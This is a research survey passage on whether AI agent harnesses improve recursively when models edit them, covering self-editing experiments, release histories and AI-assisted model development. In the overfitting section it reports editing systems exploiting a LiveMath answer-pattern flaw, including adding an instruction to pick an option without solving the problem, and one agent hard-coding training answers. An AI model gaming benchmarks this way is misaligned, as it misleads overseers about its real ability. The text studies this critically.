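Among experiments that use current frontier models, Xu's is the closest to the recursive case. The seed harness is a 49-line Python file with a short prompt, a shell and a loop. It has no limit on output length or command run time.

In each round, the model attempts 60 new tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks. The same model then starts a fresh session in the same harness, reads the complete records of those attempts and edits the harness code. It may change any part of the harness, and it keeps a notebook across rounds. The prompt warns that the edited harness will face unseen tasks, some of entirely different kinds. The model may add up to 500 lines of code in the first round, and this cap falls to 100 by the fifth. Xu added the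 cap after trial runs without one, in which the harness filled up with rules that each fitted a single task.

The table gives average scores on held-out tasks from the five benchmarks. The product is Claude Code for the GLM models and Codex for the GPT models.

| Model | Seed | Product | After five rounds | Change from seed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8 | 58.9 | 59.0 | +5.3 (1.4 to 9.1) |
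| GPT-5.6 Sol (three runs) | 55.7 | 59.6 | 60.6 | +5.0 (1.5 to 8.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2 | 54.3 | 55.1 | +1.9 (−2.0 to 6.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5 | 54.8 | 37.2 | −9.2 (−13.8 to −4.8) |

Starting from a seed harness that contained almost nothing, three of the four models quickly matched harnesses built by professional engineers. This is impressive as automation but much weaker as evidence of open-ended growth, because the professional harnesses scored only one to five points above the seed with these three models. Codex's lead over the seed with GPT-5.6 Sol was not statistically significant.

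Xu also sorted the failed runs by how they ended. With the seed harness, 10.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs ended in an error or ran out of time. After five rounds, 2.5% did, while the share of wrong answers had not fallen. Nearly all of Sol's gain came from runs that had previously failed to finish. Eliminating the remaining errors and timeouts could therefore add at most 2.5 points, and probably less, since only a little over half of the rescued runs passed. GLM-5.3 is a partial exception, since more than half of its gain came from runs that had previously finished with a wrong answer.

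On five benchmarks not used in the editing, Sol's harness beat the seed by 12.5 points on average and again matched Codex. Most of the gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, where the score rose from 34 to 90. Text searches in the seed harness could print tens of millions of characters on this benchmark, which ended 65 of the 100 runs. Truncating long outputs fixed this, and Sol then answered 57 of those 65 correctly. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was 1.6 points, with an interval that includes zero. The repair therefore carried over to tasks where the same fault occurred, but the harness did not noticeably help elsewhere.

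By the end of the second round, all four models had changed their harnesses to shorten outputs, limit how long commands could run and compact the history. None of them built a memory, a library of skills or a team of subagents, although the prompt listed these as examples. In *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for testing self-improvement, different agents' harnesses also repaired similar failures within each benchmark. These changes seem to come from a short list of common repairs that any capable model can work through.

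### How an edit can make the next one worse

GPT-5.6 Luna ended nine points below where it started because of its method of compaction. The code it wrote in the first round always kept the standing instructions and the task description but could delete everything else. In tasks with a simulated user, the user's request arrives later, as the result of a tool call, so the harness sometimes deleted it. The solver then searched for information it no longer had, and its runs grew longer.

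Luna treated the longer runs as useless repetition. Over the next three rounds it cut the retained history from 480,000 characters to 48,000, which deleted still more of what the solver needed. The share of runs that timed out rose from 6% to 31%. The results of each bad edit led Luna to make a worse one. Xu's system does not compare scores before accepting an edit, a check that might well have stopped this in the first round.

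Stronger models make the same kind of mistake. After the five rounds, Xu gave GPT-5.6 Sol two more on Claw-Eval, a benchmark that includes image and video tasks, and added a few old tasks as a safeguard. Sol's score on the image and video tasks rose by 10.4 points. But in the last round, Sol added a rule that ended a task once the agent had sent the user a message. GAIA2, one of the original benchmarks, has a category in which the situation changes after that message. Sol had solved 8 of 20 held-out tasks in this category and now solved none. The old tasks in the last round happened to include none from this category.

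There is little evidence that self-editing fails below a fixed level of ability. Luna failed with five benchmarks at once, but in a separate trial on Terminal-Bench alone, with more reasoning per step, it raised its held-out score from 51.7% to 62.1%. Its failure therefore seems to depend on how hard it is to diagnose records from such varied benchmarks. Huang and colleagues tested nine models as proposers on EVO-BENCH, and all nine improved the harness, including the weakest, Gemma-4-31B, with a gain of 6.2 points. *HarnessX* did not test a proposer weaker than Claude Opus 4.6, so its results can't settle whether there is a minimum level.

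The solver also needs some ability. Lin and colleagues found that weak models often fail to load or follow the procedures a harness offers them. The results in *Evo-Harness* (2026) are consistent with this. Its evolved guidance added 3.7 to 4.5 points for three versions of Claude Opus, but only 1.1 for Kimi-K2.5 and 0.8 for GPT-OSS.

### Strong models writing for weaker ones

EVO-BENCH always uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the solver and changes only the proposer, which works in its own fixed harness. The seed harness has only a shell and a way to submit an answer. The table compares the seed harness with the best result from any of the nine proposers and with a set of harnesses that people made for each type of work.

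| Type of task | Seed | Best evolved harness | Human-made harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 11.7 | 46.5 | 46.7 |
| Office work | 38.4 | 41.7 | 43.9 |
| General agent tasks | 48.4 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
| Overall | 29.7 | 46.3 | 47.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved the largest overall gain, 16.6 points. Most of it came from search tasks, where the seed harness lacked a web-search tool and the proposers built one. The margin over human-made harnesses on general tasks was two tasks out of 64. Huang and colleagues also chose tasks on which better harnesses had already raised scores. This suits a test of harness editing but makes the gains larger than they would be on ordinary tasks.

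The larger gains cost much more. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 9.4 points for less than $1 of model use, GLM-5.2 gained 13.8 for under $40, and Sol gained 16.6 for more than $500. These results only roughly suggest diminishing returns, because the models differ in ability as well as price and each ran only once.

*HarnessX* appears to contradict the finding that weak solvers gain little. With Opus 4.6 as the proposer, the largest gain went to the weakest solver, Qwen3.5-9B, which rose from 53.0% to 97.0% on ALFWorld's household tasks. One possible reason is that a strong proposer can do the solver's work in advance. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) reran Meta-Harness on ALFWorld with Opus 4.8 as the proposer and a tiny model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, as the solver. The success rate on the tasks used for editing rose from zero to 100%. The finished harness was a 503-line program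 that never called the model. It contained a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found and fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning them.

This would be an excellent result for someone who only needed those household tasks done. It shows that a strong model can turn its knowledge into code that takes little compute to run. But it does not show that the small model became more capable, and a frontier model has no stronger model to write its harness. Ding and colleagues did not examine the harness from *HarnessX*, so the 44-point gain in that paper may have a different explanation.

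In Wei and colleagues' training experiments, the harness that Opus 4.8 wrote for a Qwen model also raised scores, but there the Qwen model still solved the tasks itself.

It is less clear whether a finished harness still helps when used with another model. Huang and colleagues describe their evolved harnesses as transferable and report gains with three solvers. However, they seem to have rerun the editing process for each solver, which shows that the method transfers but doesn't test whether a finished harness does. Xu ran each harness only with the model that had written it. *RRSI* (2026) takes the view that the best harness suits one particular model, so developers have to redo the work with every release. The cleanest test would be to freeze one evolved harness and run it with a range of other models, including the next generation.

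### Separating overfitting from improvement

Ding and colleagues split each gain into three parts. Write S(H₀) for the score with the original harness and S(Ĥ) for the score with the evolved one. They build two further versions. One is the original harness with as much computation per task as the evolved harness uses, for example through repeated attempts. The other is the evolved harness with every detected shortcut removed. Then

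T = S(H₀ with extra computation) − S(H₀)

O = S(Ĥ) − S(Ĥ without shortcuts)

G = S(Ĥ without shortcuts) − S(H₀ with extra computation)

T is the part of the gain that extra computation alone would have produced, O is the part due to overfitting, and G is the rest. For example, a harness's score might rise from 40% to 70%, a gain of 30 points. If the original harness reaches 50% with extra computation, and the evolved version drops to 55% without its shortcuts, then T is 10 points, O is 15 and G is 5.

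They applied this to 25 combinations of editing system, benchmark and solver. In the 21 with a significant gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. The table averages their 16 reruns of Meta-Harness, all with Opus 4.8 as the proposer. CREATE tests creative association, and LiveMath is a multiple-choice test of research-level mathematics.

| Benchmark | Solvers | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
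|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 5 | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| LiveMath | 5 | 78% | 10% | 12% |
| CREATE | 2 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4 | 6% | 7% | 87% |

LiveMath has a flaw that makes overfitting easy. In 21 of the 35 questions used for editing, one option is that another answer is correct but a stronger result can be proved. That option was right all 21 times. All three editing systems found the pattern. One wrote code to detect the option's wording, another made the option the default choice, and the third added an instruction to select it without solving the problem.

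Held-out questions protect against memorised answers, but they did not expose this because the same flaw runs through the whole benchmark. With the smallest solver, the evolved harness correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that had the telltale option, but only 22 of the other 71.

The remainder on SWE-bench Verified looks like real improvement, but Ding and colleagues treat it as an upper limit because they may have missed some shortcuts. Two of the four evolved harnesses on this benchmark scored below the original on held-out bugs, even though the method had attributed their entire gain to the remainder. Outside ALFWorld, the held-out gain was smaller than the gain on the tasks used during editing in 13 of 15 cases, and less than half as large in 8. Choosing the final harness by its score on a separate validation set improved the held-out result in 10 of 16 cases and worsened it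 in 6.

One system in the study, AHE, used Opus 4.8 as both solver and proposer, so no stronger model supplied knowledge. On LiveMath it gained 48.6 points, all from the shortcut. On CREATE, three quarters of the gain came from extra computation, and on SWE-bench Verified it gained nothing. The proposer ran in a fixed harness, so the experiment did not test full recursion, but it suggests that a frontier model has much less to gain from harness editing once the benchmark's weaknesses are removed. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) cites separate work that found harness editing may not beat using more computation on each task.

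### Later rounds tend to gain less

If harness editing compounded, the gains should grow from round to round, at least until the score neared its maximum. *HarnessX* reports the round in which each run reached its best score, which the table shows alongside the starting and best scores. Most runs could last up to 15 rounds, but they would stop early if three rounds in a row passed without an accepted edit.

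| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 83.6 → 94.8 (round 7) | 76.9 → 97.8 (round 4) | 53.0 → 97.0 (round 9) |
| WebShop | 60.0 → 76.0 (round 7) | 55.0 → 73.0 (round 8) | 36.0 → 49.0 (round 7) |
| GAIA | 73.8 → 83.5 (round 11) | 73.8 → 73.8 (round 4) | 20.3 → 37.4 (round 4) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.4 → 87.3 (round 3) | 45.5 → 63.6 (round 3) | 23.6 → 41.8 (round 2) |

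Saturation could explain the ALFWorld results, where scores approach 100%, but not why Qwen peaked at 41.8% on software bugs after two rounds. Some runs also got much worse after their peak. GPT-5.4's score fell from 63.6% to 50.9% on SWE-bench Verified within two rounds, and from 73.8% to 49.5% on GAIA by the end of the run.

A customer-service test with Sonnet 4.6 shows how such a decline can happen. The proposer added a reminder to the harness in each of five successive rounds. Compliance with the service rules rose from 89.5% to 100%, then fell to 94.7% as the reminders began to conflict. A sixth reminder cut it to 80.7%. The check for accepting edits did not detect the build-up because it counted a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeded, which hid small losses in reliability. Compliance recovered two rounds later, when the proposer replaced the accumulated reminders.

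*HarnessX* avoided the GAIA decline by keeping several harnesses and sending each task to the one that had done best on it. The score then reached 87.4% in round 14 and did not fall. This is a good way to stop one repair from undoing another, but it relies on past results for the same tasks. A new task would go to the harness with the best overall record, and the study did not test how well that works.

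On EVO-BENCH, too, most proposers found a good design early and then often made harmful changes. Huang and colleagues also tested larger budgets on two models, and both scored higher each time the limit rose, from 24 to 36 to 48 hours, with more rounds allowed each time. One model's average validation score levelled off after 36 hours, while the other's kept rising at a roughly steady pace. That steady rise is the best result for later rounds in any of these studies, none of which found accelerating gains.

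Xu did not measure held-out scores between the seed and the fifth round, so how they changed in between is unknown. The decline in new code hints at a plateau. Over the five rounds of its first run, GPT-5.6 Sol added 262, 91, 54, 32 and 20 lines. Sol stayed well below the shrinking cap in every round, so the cap did not force this decline, though it may have influenced it. Sol's three runs also ended within 0.8 points of each other, which suggests a common plateau.

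Xu's early trials test this more directly by dividing a fixed total of 120 attempts into one, two, five or ten rounds of editing. With a single round, the proposer works only in the bare seed harness and never uses its own improvements. If those improvements made it a much better editor, several rounds should score clearly higher than one. The table shows held-out scores in percent.

| Rounds of editing | Sol, Terminal-Bench | Luna, Terminal-Bench | Sol, GAIA2 |
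|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed) | 73.6 | 51.7 | 44 |
| 1 | 88.5 | 52.9 | 43 |
| 2 | 79.3 | 62.1 | 48 |
| 5 | 83.9 and 85.1 | 62.1 | 54 |
| 10 | 81.6 | 62.1 | 47 |

On Terminal-Bench, Sol did best with one round. Luna needed at least two, and on GAIA2 Sol did best with five. Ten rounds never beat five. Most of these figures come from one run each, and the Terminal-Bench score comes from only 29 tasks, so the small differences mean little. More rounds also leave fewer records to read in each round, which may cancel out some of the benefit of a better harness. With ten rounds on GAIA2, the proposer wrote the text and answers of training tasks into its code. Even so, strong compounding should have shown up in at least one column.

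### Whether an improved proposer improves faster

Later gains can shrink even while the proposer gets better, because the easy repairs come first. To test whether the proposer has improved, an experimenter has to give an old and a new proposer the same fresh task and compare how far each gets. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison in *Hyperagents*.

They first let their system edit itself for 100 rounds while it worked on two tasks, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. They then took one agent from each of five runs and moved it to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the agent's proposer and gave it 50 rounds to produce a better solver. They measured the improvement as imp@50, the best new solver's test score minus the starting solver's.

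They also moved the two halves of the agent separately. The figures are medians over five runs, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| What came from the earlier runs | Gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 (0 to 13) |
| The solver only | 10 (0 to 56) |
| The proposer only | 62 (55 to 66) |
| Both | 63 (54 to 63) |

The improved proposer was far better at making improvements, even though it had gained this ability on different tasks. Agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the earlier tasks showed no such benefit. This is the strongest evidence from these experiments that editing a harness while the model's weights stay frozen can improve the ability to edit harnesses.

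The size of the gain is hard to interpret because the original proposer was almost useless. The starting solver scored zero on the grading task because its answers were in the wrong format, and the original proposer usually failed to fix even the format in 50 rounds. The starting solver for the earlier paper-judging task had the same fault. The evolved system scored 71% on that task, but random guessing would score about 50%, so much of the apparent gain came from producing valid answers.

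The tools the proposers had built were also fairly basic, mainly a log of past scores and a file of notes on what had worked. Other experiments supply similar aids from the start. Xu's proposer has a notebook, and the proposers on EVO-BENCH have instructions for tracking experiments. Adding a missing notebook can speed up all later work, but a proposer can make that improvement only once.

A longer run on the same grading task supports this more modest reading. Zhang and colleagues let both the transferred agents and the original ones keep editing themselves, including the proposer, for 200 rounds. The transferred agents' head start almost disappeared: they reached 64% and the original ones 61%, which was not a significant difference. In terms of the growth models, earlier self-improvement moved the curve to the left without clearly making it steeper. The benchmark may have hidden a lasting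 advantage, though, since a specialised grader built by people scored only 67%.

When the system started from that human-built grader, accuracy on the full benchmark rose slowly, from 56.1% to 60.1% after 200 rounds. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

A stronger test would save the proposer at regular intervals, say after 25, 50, 75 and 100 rounds, and give each version the same new job with a solver that already works. If gains compound, each version should be better at improving the solver than the one before, by a margin that does not shrink. Zhang and colleagues compared the original proposer with only one later version from each run, which shows that a proposer can improve but not whether it keeps improving.

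## Release histories and products in use

Most self-editing experiments last hours or days and start from an almost empty harness. Large teams work on commercial harnesses for months, so if gains accumulate under sustained effort, the release histories of these products should show it. But a product often gets a new model, new features and new users at about the same time, which makes it hard to tell which of them made the difference. The most useful history therefore comes from researchers who ran old releases with one fixed model.

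### Thirty-five releases, one frozen model

Ben Sghaier and colleagues did this with Qwen Code, which Alibaba developed from a copy of Google's Gemini CLI. Alibaba published 288 releases in the project's first 201 days, about ten a week, compared with 0.8 a week for Microsoft's code editor VS Code.

The researchers installed 35 successive stable releases and connected each to the same copy of Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, running on their own server. Each release attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, with a limit of ten minutes per task, for a total of 3,500 runs. The sample roughly matched the benchmark's mix of difficulty. Twenty tasks would take an engineer less than 15 minutes, 25 would take 15 minutes to an hour, and five would take one to four hours.

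The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39% and averaged 30.5%. The rank correlation between release order and score was 0.208, where 1 means every release beat the one before and 0 means no trend. The improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.231).

Token use per task rose significantly, from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones, an increase of 71%. Its correlation with release order was 0.743. A company with a fixed stock of chips could therefore run about 40% fewer tasks with the latest releases than with the early ones, at a similar success rate.

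Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the increase to an opening prompt that grew by 8% and to 18% more turns per task. Since each call resends the whole history, these two changes should add about 30 to 40%. The rest may come from longer tool outputs or from a few very long runs. Failed tasks used 2.7 times as many tokens as solved ones, so they accounted for much of the token use.

### How much improvement the study could have missed

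A flat trend over 50 tasks does not rule out a moderate gain. The two runs of each task disagreed 12.3% of the time, so luck alone would move a release's average score by about 2.5 points. Across 35 releases, luck would typically produce a gap of about 10 points between the best and the worst. The actual gap was 16 points, so some releases were probably better than others.

If the scores scatter by about 4 points around any trend, the correlation corresponds to a rise of 2 or 3 points from the first release to the last, with a 95% interval from roughly −2 to +7. The study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a steady rise of about 6 points. By these rough estimates, it rules out large, steady gains but not modest ones, and a gain of 5 points on a base of 30% would still be well worth having.

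The ten-minute limit may also have counted against later releases, because more turns take more time. Another limitation is the model, which activates only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token. Alibaba may have designed later releases for newer Qwen models that could make better use of them.

The developers were also not mainly trying to raise this score. The largest single change, of more than 14,000 lines, added an input and output format for running the program without its usual interface. Another added support for more languages. Neither would help an agent fix a bug in a Python library. The project had more than 300 automated tests, but none ran the agent on a coding benchmark, so a release that made the agent worse could pass them all. In one case, developers rewrote the search tools and changed how the harness presents tool output, and token use rose by at least half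 with no gain in tasks solved.

Qwen Code's release history shows that a lot of ordinary product development on top of a competent harness need not make a frozen model much better at fixing bugs. If those improvements had compounded, the scores should have risen well above where they started. This does not mean that half a year of deliberate optimisation achieved nothing. Qwen Code inherited a working harness, so the largest gains, from having a shell, a file editor and a loop at all, came before the first release in the study.

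The study gives little evidence about which changes helped. Releases with a larger share of new-feature code scored higher (a correlation of 0.438), but the association largely disappeared when Ben Sghaier and colleagues compared each release with the one before. They also link particular parts of the harness, such as context management, to worse efficiency. The analyses behind those links each tested up to 270 combinations of component, type of change and outcome, and only five or six were significant. Chance alone would produce about 13, so the links are not reliable.

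### Editing slows down with or without AI

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues looked at a much shorter timescale, using records from an enterprise software company. They defined a session as a series of AI-assisted commits (saved sets of code changes) less than four hours apart, which gave 401 sessions with 1,211 commits in 23 code repositories. They counted the lines added and deleted in each commit.

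In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, the amount of code changed per commit fell as the session went on. On average, each commit changed about 77% as much code as the one before, so the fifth commit in a session would be about 35% as large as the first. Shuffling the order of the commits removed the pattern, so it was not just an effect of a few unusually large commits.

This looks like the levelling off that the paper's theory predicts for an agent with a fixed set of reachable edits, but 9,395 sessions by programmers from before AI tools show the same shape, with a factor of 0.86. People also make the big changes first and then polish. The decline therefore doesn't need an explanation specific to AI, and the data can't show whether a fixed harness, a fixed model or the ordinary course of editing causes it.

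Lines of code are also a poor measure of progress, since a two-line fix at the end of a session may be what makes the program work. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also measured the net lines a session added as a share of all the lines it changed, which was about 0.55 for both Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet. Model strength made a large difference in their benchmark experiment, so this share probably doesn't reflect capability at all. Sessions that last hours are also weak evidence about how a harness improves over months.

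### What developers removed

Developers' accounts are less rigorous than either study, but they cover frontier models and explain why the harness changed. The clearest pattern is that developers remove instructions. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) found that the system prompt shrank from 188 lines in the previous version to 169 in Claude Code 2.0, which was released with Sonnet 4.5. Some of the removed lines were quick fixes for habits that the new model apparently no longer had.

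The next reduction was far larger. Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations, according to its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). It replaced an instruction to write no comments by default, and never more than one short line, with an instruction to write code that matches the code around it. Anthropic also removed examples of tool use because they narrowed what newer models tried.

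Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told the programmer Simon Willison that older models still get the full prompt (*A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, 2026). The product therefore includes instructions that its developers consider necessary for one generation of models and useless for the next, which is close to a direct case of absorption. But Anthropic gives no scores for older models with the short prompt, so the size of the lost gain is unknown.

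The 80% figure also overstates how much of the harness disappeared. Anthropic moved the instructions for code review and verification into skills, which are files the model opens when it needs them, and it now loads some tool definitions only on request. Other rules were never quite right, such as an instruction to always verify changes to a user interface, which made little sense when the user had asked for a quick change of wording. Deleting a bad rule improves the harness, but it doesn't show that the model can now do something the harness used to do for it.

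Developers can also remove whole components from a harness. An Anthropic engineer's application-building harness originally divided the work into sprints, in which the generator built one feature at a time after agreeing with the evaluator on what would count as finished. The engineer dropped the sprints when Opus 4.6 arrived, and the new model worked coherently without them for more than two hours on a browser-based music studio.

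The engineer first cut the harness back drastically but could not reproduce its earlier performance, then switched to removing one part at a time to find out which ones could go. A developer who assumes that a stronger model needs no harness may therefore remove parts that still help.

### What they kept and added

The planner stayed, because without it the generator started coding straight away and built an application with fewer features. The evaluator stayed too, but now checked the work at the end of a build instead of after each sprint. It was an unnecessary expense on tasks that the stronger model, Opus 4.6, could do reliably by itself, but it was still valuable on harder ones. On the music studio, for example, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button recorded nothing. This evidence comes from a few builds and one engineer's judgement.

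Claude Code gained many parts while its prompt shrank. Anthropic lists automatic memory, skills, tool search, and separate agents that check work against a written standard. For web search, Anthropic let Opus 4.6 write code to filter tool results before they entered the context window, which raised its BrowseComp score from 45.3% to 61.6%. Letting it start subagents improved on the best single-agent runs by a further 2.8%.

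Some old components, such as the memory folder, became more useful with newer models. After 14,000 steps of a Pokémon game, Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files in its memory folder, including two near-identical notes about caterpillars, and was still in the second town. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had ten organised files, with a list of lessons from its own mistakes, and had won three gym badges. Part of that progress surely came from better play rather than better notes, and Anthropic doesn't separate the two.

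OpenAI has reported an even larger effect, which Huang cites. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning and compacting the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut token use to a sixth. Context management can evidently still matter a great deal for a strong model. But much of this gain is probably one-time, because the baseline threw away earlier reasoning, which is a serious handicap on a long puzzle.

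All of these accounts come from companies that sell the models or tools. These companies have reason to present their new models as needing less help and their new features as valuable, and they rarely publish blog posts about additions that failed. The accounts are good evidence that developers often replace components, but much weaker evidence of how much the replacements help.

Product teams also aim for things that benchmarks don't measure. Wu told Willison that the team ships a feature only if enough Anthropic employees keep using it. Users complain when the agent finishes two of five parts and asks whether to continue, so the team writes tests for that kind of behaviour. A harness could improve for years in this way without scoring higher on SWE-bench.

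### Models trained for their own harness

Heule and Katz of Cursor, which makes a coding editor, report in *Continually improving our agent harness* that they spend weeks fitting the harness to each new model's strengths and quirks.

A company that makes its own models can also adapt the model to the harness. OpenAI (2025) introduced GPT-5-Codex as a version of GPT-5 further optimised for coding in Codex. Gabriel Chua of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), says the company trains its Codex models with the harness present, so they learn to use tools, compact the history and check their work. The engineers also shape the harness around how the model works. Cursor trained its own model, Composer, using reinforcement learning in which the model could call any tool in Cursor's harness, according to the company's announcement, which Willison also quotes.

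Cursor later made summarising the agent's own history part of Composer's training. This lets the company train on runs much longer than the context window. The training presumably also rewards summaries that keep what later steps need. This part of the harness is still needed to replace the old history with the summary, but the model learns to write better summaries.

Little is known about how much such training adds. METR's comparison of Codex with a generic harness used the ordinary GPT-5, so it does not measure this effect. Arjmandi found almost no overall difference between vendors' harnesses and a neutral one. The smaller GPT-5.4 models might gain so much in Codex because they were trained for it, or just because small models need more help.

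The best controlled evidence is still Wei and colleagues' experiment, in which a medium-sized open model lost more than half of its gain when it was returned to the original harness. A company could run a cleaner test by training two copies of a model, one in the company's own harness and one across many, and testing both in every harness.

Joint training makes it harder to tell whether harness gains last. A component that the next model trains with is likely to survive, because the company has chosen to keep it. Anthropic still builds Claude Code on the shell and text editor that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in 2024, and reports that its models keep getting better at using the shell. Those gains persist, but they are partly in the models' weights, so they may not help another company's model. A harness with different tools might also have done as well if the model had trained in it.

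### Predicting which components survive

In mathematics, developers rebuilt a whole harness within two months. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes Danus, a team of theorem-proving agents from July 2026, and its successor, Pharos, from September. In Danus, a main agent assigns small problems to workers, and a separate verifier checks each result. Accepted results go into a "fact graph" that records the dependencies between facts. Workers can then use a fact without rereading its proof.

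Pharos is a redesign of Danus for GPT-6 Astra that keeps the workers, the verifier and the fact graph. The developers removed the consultant, a stronger model that Danus had asked for advice every hour or two, and replaced periodic summaries with a live list of possible routes to a proof. They also allowed large numerical computations. Danus workers spent about ten minutes on each fact, while Pharos workers spend one to two hours on harder ones. This resembles Anthropic's removal of sprints, since in both cases a stronger model could take on larger pieces of work.

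Liu's examples suggest that the rebuilt harness still helps. Pharos found a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a known theorem in geometry, in just under 20 hours. Three mathematicians had tried and failed to guide the same model to a solution through its web interface. But Pharos ran seven workers in parallel and probably used far more computation. Liu also worked on these systems and chose which cases to present. Running Danus with GPT-6 Astra on the same problem would show what the redesign itself added.

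Liu proposes from this experience that components that make up for a model's weaknesses tend to become unnecessary, while those that provide structure or manage context, such as separate roles and a limited context for each agent, do not obviously depend on model strength. Some harness will always be needed when a task is longer than the context window. The table applies this rule to the cases above.

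| Component | Why developers added it | Type under Liu's rule | With a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules and examples in Claude Code | Older models showed poor judgement without them | Makes up for a weakness | Mostly gone |
| Consultant in Danus | The other agents needed expert advice | Makes up for a weakness | Gone |
| Context resets | Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up too early | Could be either | Gone |
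| Sprints | Models lost track of long builds | Could be either | Gone |
| Planner | The generator attempted too little | Could be either | Still in use |
| Separate evaluator | Agents praise their own work | Structure | Still in use, but only worth its cost on harder tasks |
| Compaction | The context window is finite | Manages context | Still in use, and more effective |
| Fact graph | A long proof has many connected parts | Structure | Still in use |

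The rule fits the clear cases, but it can be hard to decide which type a component is. Context resets manage context and sprints provide structure, so both should have lasted if function were what mattered. Their removal was predictable, however, because both were added to correct a particular model's bad behavior on long tasks. The reason for adding a component therefore seems to be a better guide to whether it will last than its function. Compaction addresses a limit that every current model has, whereas resets addressed the behavior of one model.

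The planner doesn't fit even this version of the rule. Attempting too little is also a habit that training could change, yet the planner was still useful with Opus 4.6. A later model may make it redundant, but the same could be said of any component that lasts longer than expected, so this defence would protect the rule from every counterexample. A fairer test would be for developers to write down, before the next model arrives, which parts they expect to remove, and then check those predictions by removing every part in turn.

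## The indirect route: harnesses that help build the next model

Harnesses can also contribute to a second feedback loop by helping to improve the next model's weights. Researchers use the current model in its harness to produce training data, write code, run experiments and look for better algorithms. This work yields a better model, which may in turn support a better harness. A component that developers delete when the new model arrives may therefore have helped to build that model.

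The loop in which harnesses help build the next model can matter even if no harness adds much to a given model. Suppose a company needs 12 months to build each new model without a harness, and a harness then makes its researchers 50% more productive, so the next model takes 8 months. If researchers using each later harness are also 50% more productive than they would be without one, every later model also takes 8 months. The company is permanently faster, but its progress doesn't accelerate. If the gains over working without a harness are 50%, then 100%, then 200%, the models take 8, 6 and 4 months. The example assumes that only researchers' work limits the pace, and it leaves out that ideas get harder to find, which the returns parameter covers.

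### What AlphaEvolve's saving was worth

In one measured case, AlphaEvolve, a coding system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, sped up the training of Gemini, the model family it runs on. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the harness stores the best ones and puts them into later prompts. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, which made that step 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The step must have taken up only about 5% of the training time before the change.

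A 1% saving shortens a 100-day training run by one day. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, 1% more of it equals about 1.6 days of progress. If Google DeepMind spent the saved day on further training, and the resulting model found a saving 1% larger than it otherwise would have, the next run would be shorter by an extra 0.01%, or 14 minutes. Halving the training time would take 69 separate savings of 1%, and the easiest ones are usually found first.

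The benefit is somewhat larger than the compute saving, because Google DeepMind also reported that optimising this kind of code now took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. But a feedback loop can clearly be complete and still have very little effect.

The harness and the model both contributed. In Google DeepMind's tests on two mathematical problems, removing the evolutionary search made results worse, and so did using only a smaller model. Liu notes that systems of this type work best when the objective is a number a program can compute. A program can measure training time but not how promising a research idea is.

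### Data, code and experiments

Records of successful runs in a harness can become training data for the next model, as in the training experiments. Ren and colleagues describe harness edits as faster and easier to reverse than changes to the weights, but less stable. A company can therefore try an improvement in the harness first and then train the model on what works.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on code. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a few percent before Claude Code launched in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

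The timing gives a rough idea of how much the harness contributed. Output per engineer was flat through 2024, when engineers copied suggestions out of a chat window, and began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code itself. That was largely a change of harness. Brilliantov and colleagues found that the same change from a chat interface to a coding environment brought the largest gain in their machine-learning experiments.

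Most of the later growth probably came from better models. In an analysis of Anthropic's figures that some colleagues dispute, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) reports that output reached 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Claude Code had been available for most of a year before the rise from 2.5 to 8 times, which coincided with the much stronger Mythos Preview. This is only suggestive, because Anthropic kept changing the harness too.

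Anthropic also gives each new model the same task of speeding up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The agent needs a harness to run and time each version of the code, but the 17-fold improvement between models is probably mostly due to the models themselves. The 52-fold result does not mean that frontier training could run 52 times as fast. AlphaEvolve gained only 1% on code that experts had already optimised, although it used much weaker models.

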